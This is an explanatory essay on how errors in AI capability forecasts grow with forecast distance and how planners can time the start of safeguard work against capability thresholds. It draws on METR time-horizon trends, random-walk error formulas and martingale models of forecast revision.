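# How AI capability forecast error grows with distance, and when to begin work on safeguards

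## The planning problem: a threshold, a building time and a forecast

Safeguards against dangerous AI capabilities take time to build. To have one working when the capability arrives, a developer has to start earlier, and has to choose the start date using a forecast that may be wrong. Suppose a developer wants to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft before any of its models can help an expert design a new biological weapon. The security work takes 12 months, and the developer expects the first model with that ability in 36 months. If the forecast is exactly right, the work can wait until month 24, but forecasts three years out seldom are.

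The question arises for AI because developers have made promises of this form. Many have published safety policies that name capabilities that would pose severe risks, and commit to having specified safeguards in place when a model has them. The research nonprofit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve developers with such policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. Others face the same problem with less information. For example, a hospital network that wants to secure its software before AI models can attack it without human help must also guess when models will be able to do so.

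### The timeline

The *capability threshold* is a stated level of AI ability at which a given safeguard must already be working. In the example, it is the ability to give useful help to an expert designing a new biological weapon. The *crossing date* is the date the first relevant model reaches that threshold. Which models are relevant depends on the safeguard. A developer securing its own weights needs to watch only its own models, but the hospital network has to consider anyone's. The *lead time* is the time from starting work on the safeguard to having it working, which is 12 months in the example.

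*Forecast distance* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, so the developer's first forecast has a distance of 36 months. The *date error* is the gap between the forecast crossing date and the actual one. If the model arrives in month 30, the date error is six months in the dangerous direction, because the model is early. The *margin* is the time a planner adds to the lead time to allow for date error.

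C is the actual crossing date and L is the lead time. Work that begins on date S finishes on S + L, so the safeguard is ready in time only if S + L is no later than C. The latest safe start is therefore C − L. With a lead time of 12 months and a crossing in month 36, that is month 24.

Nobody knows C in advance, so the planner has to use a forecast. The latest safe start is a full lead time before the crossing, so the decision to begin by then rests on a forecast with a distance of at least L, however good later forecasts are. In month 33 the developer will probably have an excellent idea of whether the crossing is due in month 36. But work that begins in month 33 ends in month 45, nine months after the crossing would be due. The developer may respond by hurrying or holding a model back, but it cannot recover the lost time.

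The problem is a little harder than this because the latest safe start depends on the crossing date, and the planner knows neither in advance. Suppose the crossing will come in month 30, which makes month 18 the latest safe start. If the forecast in month 18 is still for month 36, the developer thinks it can wait six more months before starting, and does nothing yet. Two months later, new data move the forecast to the correct date, month 30, and the developer begins at once. The safeguard is ready in month 32, two months late, even though the developer followed the best available forecast throughout and corrected it as soon as the evidence allowed.

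A safeguard's lead time determines how far ahead planners need to forecast. A safeguard that takes three months to build needs a forecast that is accurate three months ahead, while one that takes two years needs a forecast that is accurate two years ahead, which is much harder to produce. Shortening the lead time, for example by hiring in advance or buying slow-to-deliver hardware first, has much the same effect as improving the forecast, because planners no longer need to look as far ahead.

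### Starting too early and starting too late

A planner who starts too early puts staff and money into a safeguard that stands idle when they could have been used elsewhere, or builds a safeguard for conditions that later change. The second loss is harder to estimate. A developer that secures its model weights in year one designs that security around its data centres, chips and working habits at the time. By the crossing date, it may have moved its models to other hardware and given much of its internal work to AI agents with their own access. Part of the security work would then protect an arrangement that no longer exists.

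If a planner starts too late, there is no protection between the crossing date and the day the safeguard works. The developer can try to close this gap by withholding the model, which trades a safety risk for a commercial loss. Only someone who controls the model can do this, so the hospital network cannot. Withholding the model does little in the security example, because a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

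The margin moves a plan between these two errors. If the forecast crossing date is F and the margin is M, the planner begins on F − L − M and has a working safeguard on F − M. The safeguard is late only if the crossing beats its forecast by more than M. For a forecast crossing in month 36 and a lead time of 12 months, the outcomes look like this:

| Margin | Start | Ready | Crossing in month 27 | Crossing in month 36 | Crossing in month 45 |
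|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24 | Month 36 | 9 months unprotected | Just in time | 9 months early |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 30 | 3 months unprotected | 6 months early | 15 months early |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 3 months early | 12 months early | 21 months early |

A bigger margin reduces exposure and adds idle time, month for month, but it does not change the date error. It also makes the planner commit sooner, using a forecast that is likely to be worse. With a 12-month margin, the planner must decide in month 12, when the forecast crossing is still 24 months away, instead of waiting for the forecast available in month 24.

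Two simplifying assumptions hold from here on, except where noted. The first is that the planner knows the lead time, so all of the uncertainty is in the crossing date. Real projects overrun, and a three-month overrun does the same harm as a crossing that comes three months early. The second is that date errors are roughly symmetric, meaning that a crossing is about as likely to come six months before its forecast date as six months after. A plan with no margin is then late about half the time, which is reason enough to include one. Symmetry cannot hold exactly at long distances, because a crossing forecast for 36 months from now can come at most 36 months early, but it can come ten years late or never.

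### The task time horizon

Forecasters can't extrapolate from a threshold stated only in words, such as "useful help to an expert". They need a number that rises over time, and most of the numerical examples below use METR's *task time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. It measures ability, whereas a forecast horizon in other fields is a distance into the future. A model with a task time horizon of 27 hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours.

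Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation; one eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips. For most of the tasks METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the work against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary kind). AI agents then attempted the same tasks several times each. For each model the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

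p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The estimated horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

The horizons of successive leading models lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, which means that the horizon doubles at a steady interval. Kwa and colleagues put this *doubling time* at 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. It has since shortened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

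A time horizon describes how hard a task is, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length and always failed at another third. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and horizons vary greatly by subject. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

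The estimated time horizon of a single model is imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR calculated that interval by randomly resampling the tasks and runs many times. The method treats the human times as exact, although METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The doubling time is more reliable, because a set of tasks that is too easy raises every model's horizon similarly and leaves the slope of the line about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

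Even with a steady doubling time, though, progress may be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A planner who sets a threshold in hours is using the time horizon as a proxy for the ability that causes concern, and the two may not rise at the same rate.

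With those cautions, a planner can use the doubling time to estimate when AI will reach a capability threshold. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the present horizon. For example, Kwa and colleagues count a month of human work as 167 hours. Reaching that threshold from the present horizon of 27 hours would take about 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at the recent rate.

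The same arithmetic gives the latest safe start as a level of ability. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in 12 months, so work on a 12-month safeguard has to begin by the time models reach a tenth of the threshold. That is about 17 hours here, and models have already passed it. If the recent rate holds, the latest safe start was about two and a half months before METR published its November figures. If progress slows to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, models will cross the threshold in about 18 months, and the planner can wait about six months before starting.

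## Why forecasts get worse with distance: shocks, uncertain rates and the wrong curve

A forecast of a crossing date can miss for three reasons. Progress is subject to shocks, which are good and bad years that nobody can foresee. The forecaster has to estimate the usual rate of progress from a limited record, so the estimate will be somewhat off. Progress may also follow a different kind of curve from the one the forecaster extended. All three errors grow with forecast distance, though at different speeds. A simple formula covers the errors from shocks and uncertain rates. No such formula exists for the error from extending the wrong curve, which may well do the most harm at long distances.

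### Shocks add up

The formula comes from research on what technologies cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied yearly costs for products ranging from transistors to solar panels. The cost of an improving technology tends to fall by about the same percentage each year, so its logarithm falls along a roughly straight line, much as the logarithm of the task time horizon rises along one. Farmer and Lafond described this with a *random walk with drift*:

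y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the measure in year t, and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in y_t. The shock in year t is n_t, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. The drift is negative for costs and positive for AI ability, but the mathematics is the same.

In the random walk model, each year starts from where the last one ended. Suppose a developer finds a better training method, and the time horizon rises by one doubling more than usual. The extra doubling stays, and later progress builds on it. An ordinary straight-line fit treats the same surprise as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially at short distances, although most of their records were too short to formally test one model against the other.

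Over a distance of τ years the drift adds μτ, and the shocks add their sum:

y_{t+τ} = y_t + μτ + n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ}

A forecaster who knew μ exactly would forecast y_t + μτ and miss by the sum of the shocks. Good and bad years partly cancel, so this sum typically grows more slowly than the number of years. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up to τK², and the typical error is the square root of that, K√τ. A forecast four years ahead is therefore typically off by about twice as much as a forecast one year ahead.

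### The growth rate is an estimate

In practice the forecaster has to estimate μ, and the natural estimate is the average of the last m yearly changes, which has variance K²/m. That average is the total change over the m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values in the record, and an unusual value at either end can skew it.

The forecaster then applies the same mistaken rate to every future year, so the yearly errors all add up in the same direction. If the estimated rate is too high by a tenth of a doubling a year, the forecast is too high by a tenth of a doubling after one year and a whole doubling after ten. In general, the error is τ(μ − μ̂), where μ̂ is the estimated rate, and its typical size is Kτ/√m.

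The past shocks that distort the estimated rate are independent of the shocks still to come, so the two variances simply add, which gives K²(τ + τ²/m). The remaining complication is that the forecaster does not know K either. Farmer and Lafond estimate it from the scatter of the same m changes, and they measure forecast errors in multiples of this estimate, so that they can compare calm technologies with volatile ones. A normally distributed error divided by an estimated standard deviation follows Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With m changes its variance is (m − 1)/(m − 3), and this multiplies the rest:

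normalised mean squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which would add error even with an unlimited record. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the rate, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front accounts for estimating volatility from a small sample, since a few calm years can make a technology look more predictable than it is. This fraction doubles the mean squared error when m is 5 but adds only 7% when m is 30. If the record contains three changes or fewer, the mean squared error is not finite.

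The two terms in the bracket are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecaster looks as far ahead as the record goes back. At shorter distances the shocks dominate, and the error grows roughly with the square root of distance. At longer distances the misjudged rate dominates, and the error grows almost in proportion to distance. With ten yearly changes on record, the formula gives these errors:

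| Distance | Future shocks (τ) | Misjudged rate (τ²/m) | Mean squared error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 yearly shocks |
| 5 years | 5 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 yearly shocks |
| 10 years | 10 | 10 | 25.7 | 5.1 yearly shocks |

Here, "yearly shock" means the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. Misjudging the rate accounts for about a tenth of the squared error one year ahead and half of it ten years ahead.

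The periods in the formula don't have to be years. A forecaster who trusts only the last two and a half years of AI data has ten quarterly changes, and the same table applies with quarters in place of years. Misjudging the rate then matters as much as future shocks for a forecast only two and a half years ahead, well within the range that planners of slow safeguards care about.

METR's estimates show the effect of an uncertain rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that on METR's updated tasks the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For a threshold five doublings away, that interval puts the crossing between 535 and 805 days from now, a range of nine months. For a threshold ten doublings away, the range is 18 months. These ranges leave out future shocks, which widen them.

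Real errors also tend to be larger than the simple formula implies, because good years tend to follow good years. When Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the past costs of 53 technologies, the errors grew with distance about as expected, but the mean squared error was roughly twice as large. They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

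Here v_t is the new shock and θ is the share that carries over. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors well. In the example with ten yearly changes, the approximate formula for this version leaves the one-year error at about 1.2 yearly shocks but raises the five-year error from 3.1 to 4.0 and the ten-year error from 5.1 to 6.7. Shocks seem likely to carry over in AI too, where one new training method can improve several releases in a row.

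### From capability error to date error

The formula so far gives the error in capability, on a logarithmic scale, but a planner needs the error in months. Let d be the number of doublings between present ability and the threshold, so that the forecast crossing is d/μ years away. If ability on that day is one doubling short, models will reach the threshold one doubling time late, which is 3.6 months at the recent rate and seven months at the older one. So the date error is approximately the capability error divided by the growth rate.

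For shocks alone, the capability error after τ years is K√τ, so the date error is K√τ/μ. Substituting τ = d/μ and squaring gives a date variance of dK²/μ³.

We can also derive this result from Brownian motion with drift, which is what a random walk becomes when its steps are infinitely short. Its *first-passage time* is the moment when it first reaches a given level. For a level d above the start, with drift μ and volatility σ, this time has mean d/μ and variance dσ²/μ³, where σ corresponds to K.

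The shortcut loses the shape of the distribution. First-passage times have a longer late tail than early tail, and an uncertain growth rate makes the difference larger. In the example with ten doublings to go, the interval runs from 240 days before the central date to 300 days after it. Treating date errors as symmetric is still a fair approximation at moderate distances.

The variance of the crossing date falls with the cube of the growth rate μ, so fast progress narrows the date error sharply. If a threshold is five doublings away and a typical yearly shock is half a doubling, a doubling time of seven months puts the forecast crossing 35 months away, and shocks cause a typical date error of 6.0 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the crossing is 18 months away and the typical error is 2.2 months. Faster progress leaves less time for shocks to build up before the crossing, and it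 makes up for any given shock sooner. The date error from a misjudged rate falls with the square of the growth rate if the record is equally long, which is faster than the typical error from shocks, which falls with the growth rate to the power 1.5.

That comparison assumes the same noise at both speeds, but faster progress may be noisier. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks. The logarithm of transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year with a typical shock of 0.24, while for American milk both figures were 0.02. A straight line fitted to all the technologies gives the typical shock, K, as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that technological investment may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

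Doubling the speed of progress reduces the error in the predicted date of reaching a given threshold by a factor of about 2.8 if the noise stays the same, but only about 1.4 if the noise rises in proportion to speed. The evidence compares different technologies, so it does not show whether a single technology becomes noisier as it speeds up.

Dividing K by μ gives the typical date error, from shocks alone, for a crossing one year away. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, that is about six months for transistors and 18 months for solar panels. Both errors double for a crossing four years away, so a planner should have expected to be wrong by about a year even for transistors, perhaps the most famously regular trend in technology.

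Measurement error, by contrast, does not build up with distance. METR notes that the error bars on a single model's time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest recent models. An error of a factor of two moves the forecast date by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the recent rate, whether the threshold is one year away or five. Measurement error is therefore part of the error floor, the date error that remains however close the threshold is.

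### The wrong curve

Everything above assumes the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve. The random walk drifts along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the true slope of that line never changes. If the real path bends, the forecast has a trend-shape error, which a longer record of the old trend does not reduce.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured how much the choice of curve matters for AI. Moss refitted METR's data with a Bayesian version of the statistical models that examiners use to score tests, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. In the linear version, ability rises steadily, so the time horizon grows exponentially. In the quadratic version, the growth of ability accelerates. A power law can bend up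 or down, and here it bent up. In the saturating version, ability levels off.

All four fitted the past about equally well. Moss scored them on how well they predicted results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. Their forecasts were far apart:

| Curve | One-month tasks | 95% interval | 125-year tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
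| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The linear and quadratic curves reach the threshold for one-month tasks ten months apart, and the threshold for 125-year tasks 31 months apart. The saturating curve almost never reaches either. These fits predate the models that reached 27 hours, so the dates are outdated, but the gaps between them show how quickly reasonable curves separate. If a straight line and a quadratic have the same height and slope today, the gap in capability between them grows with the square of the distance, which is faster than the error from shocks or from a misjudged rate.

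Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from Moss's initial assumption, so METR's record contains almost no information about it.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while Moss's main fits used only the newer set of results. The researcher guessed that the straight line and a power law with only a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, with scores within about three points of each other, but none could easily follow a visible kink in the trend, roughly where the newer data begin. The longer record therefore doesn't settle which smooth curve is right, and the kink suggests that the true path may not be a smooth curve.

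The other dispute was about reliability. Moss had argued that METR overstates the time horizon at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average. The METR researchers answered that their method already includes the hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The disagreement probably arose because Moss pooled tasks that people had been timed on with tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

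Moss withdrew the description of METR's method but kept the concern that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This variation matters to a planner whose threshold requires reliable success. In Moss's tables, the forecast date for 80% success on one-month tasks differs by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve, between tasks of average difficulty for their length and tasks drawn at random.

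Moss warned that all these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact, but this seems to matter less than Moss feared. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertain human times, the confidence intervals on models' horizons widened by 14% and the doubling time barely changed. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time itself, but this remains untested.

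A curve can also bend because the measuring scale changes. Nguyen and Fithian point out that even if METR could build much longer tasks, their difficulty for an AI may not keep rising with length as it has so far. If week-long tasks are barely harder for an AI than day-long ones, the time horizon will jump without a comparable gain in ability.

Some researchers think that progress will soon level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argued in February that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. Its suggested curve is the product of two S-curves, each of which rises quickly and then flattens. One is for the underlying language model and the other is for *reasoning*, the practice of training models to work through a problem at length before answering. The plateau has not come so far, and the November figures from Kinniment and colleagues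 show growth speeding up. The data still cannot rule out a later plateau, because the early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential and a ceiling does not show up in the data until models get close to it.

Knowing the right curve would help, but errors from shocks and uncertain rates would remain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for forecasting technologies known to follow an S-curve. Its 90% interval for the energy solar panels will supply in 2050 still runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range.

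### What can change the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the best evidence that the AI trend has already bent once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: its own index of many benchmarks, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves included a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

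Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. It fitted each one to the early data, compared its predictions with all the later data, then added one more data point and repeated. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. On three of the four measures, a single straight line since 2023 did clearly worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

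The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could easily have missed it. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the abilities relevant to biological weapons may not have sped up by the same amount.

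Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The six-month test is also limited as a guide for planning, because two curves that both forecast well over six months can still be years apart at the distances in Moss's table.

A forecaster could hardly have predicted this break from the earlier data. It came when developers began to make much heavier use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a developer lets a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever leads to correct answers. This happened in 2024, around the time models started to produce long chains of reasoning and use more computing power for each answer. Because these changes came together, Epoch AI does not attribute the speed-up to any one of them.

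The same mechanism could make the speed-up temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argued that reinforcement learning had been cheap to expand because it began as a small share of developers' spending on computing. Once it takes up a large share, developers can expand it only as fast as their total computing budget, and the doubling time should return to about seven months. The essay predicted that this slowdown would begin in 2026 or 2027, but the figures from Kinniment and colleagues do not show it yet. Even a temporary speed-up would permanently bring forward the dates at which AI reaches later time horizons. Two years of doubling every three and a half months leave the time horizon about ten times longer than two years at the old rate.

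Limits on computing power could slow the trend further. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, noted that the time horizon and the computing power used in training both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assumed that better algorithms also depend on spending on computing, and derived that the horizon must grow in proportion to computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, they estimated that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

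Recent events fit that model poorly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the world's quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Yet the time horizon grew faster over the same period. This suggests that something besides computing power has been driving progress, but it does not refute the model, because global capacity is a loose guide to how much computing power developers use to train any one AI system.

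One candidate is AI itself. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no loop in which AI systems improve AI software without more computing power, but something like the start of one may now be visible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct study of it, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

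The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. If a threshold was 24 months away at the old pace, a speed-up of 1.1 times brings it to about 22 months and one of 2.9 times to about eight. A planner whose safeguard takes 12 months to prepare would have ten months to spare in the first case and would already be four months late in the second. There is also little reason to expect the pace to stay where it is, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

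### Why computed intervals leave this error out

Most published intervals for crossing dates assume a particular shape for the curve. A typical example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), extends METR's trend to tasks that take a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. To get a range of dates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the list of past models and fitted a straight line to each. They state that the range reflects variation among those models and holds only if the trend continues. Because every fit is a straight line, the range cannot account for a future bend in the trend.

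Intervals based on how closely a curve fits past data have a similar weakness. Several earlier studies found such intervals too narrow, as Farmer and Lafond note. Farmer and Lafond instead used hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at the time and checked against what happened next. Their model does not represent abrupt changes of trend, but some of their technologies went through such changes, which increased the hindcast errors. Intervals based on those errors therefore include some allowance for trend breaks, as large and as frequent as they have been in other technologies. That allowance is probably too small for AI, which, unlike solar panels, can help design its successors.

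Comparing several extrapolation methods protects against forecast error less than it seems to, because methods that agree may all miss the same coming change. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

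A break in a trend is also hard to recognize when it happens. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry describe the signal as a series of short-range forecast errors that all have the same sign and keep getting larger, so one surprising model is not enough to establish a break. When Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but that the score was only one data point.

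Before knowing which curve is right, a planner can use several at once. In Moss's results, the linear curve alone gives a 95% interval of 28 months for when AI reaches 125-year tasks. A range that covers the linear, quadratic and power-law intervals runs from July 2028 to October 2033, or 63 months. For one-month tasks, combining the three curves widens the range from 14 months to 26. Neither combined range includes the saturating curve, under which AI may never reach those tasks. The four curves fit past data about equally well, so how much weight to give each depends on the planner's beliefs about reinforcement learning, computing power and AI's role in AI research.

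## How re-forecasting shrinks the error, and where the shrinking stops

Developers release new models every few months, so a planner whose first forecast has a 63-month range can later forecast the same crossing date with more data and less distance to cover. The error usually shrinks, but it never reaches zero.

### One cycle of re-forecasting

Re-forecasting begins with measuring the newest models. METR first tries a model on a small practice set of tasks. It chooses a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages each step of the work, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of budget. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

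The new measurement reduces the error from shocks, because any good or bad years since the last forecast are now in the record and only the remaining years can bring surprises. The forecaster then re-estimates the growth rate from the longer record, which reduces the error from a misjudged rate. The data may also fit one curve better than another and so reduce the trend-shape error, although Moss's results suggest that this happens slowly. The forecaster then issues a new distribution for the crossing date, and the planner compares it with the lead time.

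One surprise can change both the level of ability and the growth rate used in a forecast. Suppose a forecast uses a five-year record to predict ability three years ahead, and in the next year ability rises by one doubling more than expected. The higher level raises the forecast for the end of the third year by one doubling. The estimated growth rate, now an average over six years, also rises by a sixth of a doubling a year, which adds another third of a doubling over the remaining two years.

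The random walk from the previous section shows how much a planner gains by re-forecasting. The table assumes a doubling time of seven months, a typical yearly shock of half a doubling, and a record that starts out five years long and grows. The last column adds a lasting measurement error of half a doubling, roughly what METR's usual error bars of a factor of two in each direction imply.

| Time to forecast crossing | Length of record | Typical date error | With measurement error |
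|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 5 years | 7.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 24 months | 6 years | 5.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | 7 years | 3.7 months | 5.1 months |
| 0 months | 8 years | 0 months | 3.5 months |

### How much a later forecast will settle

The *law of total variance* splits today's uncertainty into what a later review will probably settle and what it will leave open. If C is the crossing date and D is the data that the planner will have at the review, then

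Var(C) = E[Var(C | D)] + Var(E[C | D])

The left side is today's variance. The first term on the right is the variance left after the review, averaged over everything the data might show. The last term is the variance of the revision, which measures how far the central date is likely to move.

In the table, the variance without measurement error falls from 59 to 33 months squared over the first year. The difference of 26 is the variance of the revision, so a planner who expects the forecast to sharpen this much should also expect its central date to move by about five months.

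The law guarantees less variance only on average, and a single re-forecast can widen the range. In the earlier example of a threshold five doublings away, the crossing is 35 months off on the slower trend, with a typical error of 6.0 months, and 18 months off on the faster one, with a typical error of 2.2 months. The forecaster gives the faster trend a 10% chance. The next review has a one-in-five chance of showing strong results, which would raise this to 50%. Otherwise, ordinary results will rule the faster trend out.

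| Forecast | Chance of the faster trend | Mean crossing date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | Month 33.3 | 7.7 months |
| After ordinary results | 0% | Month 35.0 | 6.0 months |
| After strong results | 50% | Month 26.5 | 9.6 months |

The average variance falls from 59 to 47, as the law requires. But if the results are strong, the planner learns that the crossing is probably closer while becoming less sure of its date. The mean is also a poor guide in that case, because month 26.5 falls between two likelier dates.

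In early 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in METR's data at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. A forecaster who had relied on the old trend now had two rates to consider.

### Why good revisions are unpredictable

If a forecaster expects next month's forecast to give a date two months earlier than today's does, they already have the evidence for that change and should make it now. A good forecaster's next forecast therefore equals the current one on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

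Planners in manufacturing have used this idea for decades. Heath and Jackson (1994), in *Modeling the Evolution of Demand Forecasts with Application to Safety Stock Analysis*, proposed the *martingale model of forecast evolution*, which describes how demand forecasts change as the date approaches. Toktay and Wein, in *Analysis of a Forecasting-Production-Inventory System with Stationary Demand*, also credit Graves and colleagues, who worked on it from 1986. Safety stock is the spare inventory a factory keeps in case demand exceeds the forecast, so it serves the same purpose as a planner's margin. Jiang's slides on Heath and Jackson's paper describe a monthly cycle in which the factory forecasts several months of demand, makes a plan, carries out only the current month's part, and then forecasts again.

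The error in a forecast is the sum of all later revisions to it (*Forecast Relative Error Decomposition*, 2024). A good forecaster's revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the original error. In the first table, the yearly revisions have variances of 26, 19 and 14, which add up to the original error variance of 59.

Revisions to different forecasts can be correlated. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (2026) uses the martingale model to generate artificial forecasts, and includes a correlation that makes updates more likely to have the same sign. A developer with several capability thresholds should expect similar correlation, since one better training method can bring forward the dates when several thresholds are crossed.

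Forecast revisions become useful earlier when shocks last. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) simulated a process in which each shock shrinks by a fifth at every step. Forecasts for step 40 barely moved until about step 25, because the effects of earlier shocks would mostly fade by step 40. Shocks last in a random walk, which resembles AI progress more closely, so the planner learns something even from an early review.

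A run of revisions in one direction suggests a systematic error in the forecasts. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, five in a row will agree only one time in 16. A common cause is a forecaster who updates the level after every release but never the growth rate, and so repeats the same mistake. The remedy is to move the forecast further than the latest model alone would justify.

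A run of revisions in the same direction doesn't always indicate bias, though. In the example with two possible trends, ordinary results are 80% likely and move the date later by 1.7 months, while strong results move it earlier by 6.8 months. The average revision, weighted by probability, is zero, but the forecaster will usually postpone the date. A series of small postponements is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a series of large moves to earlier dates.

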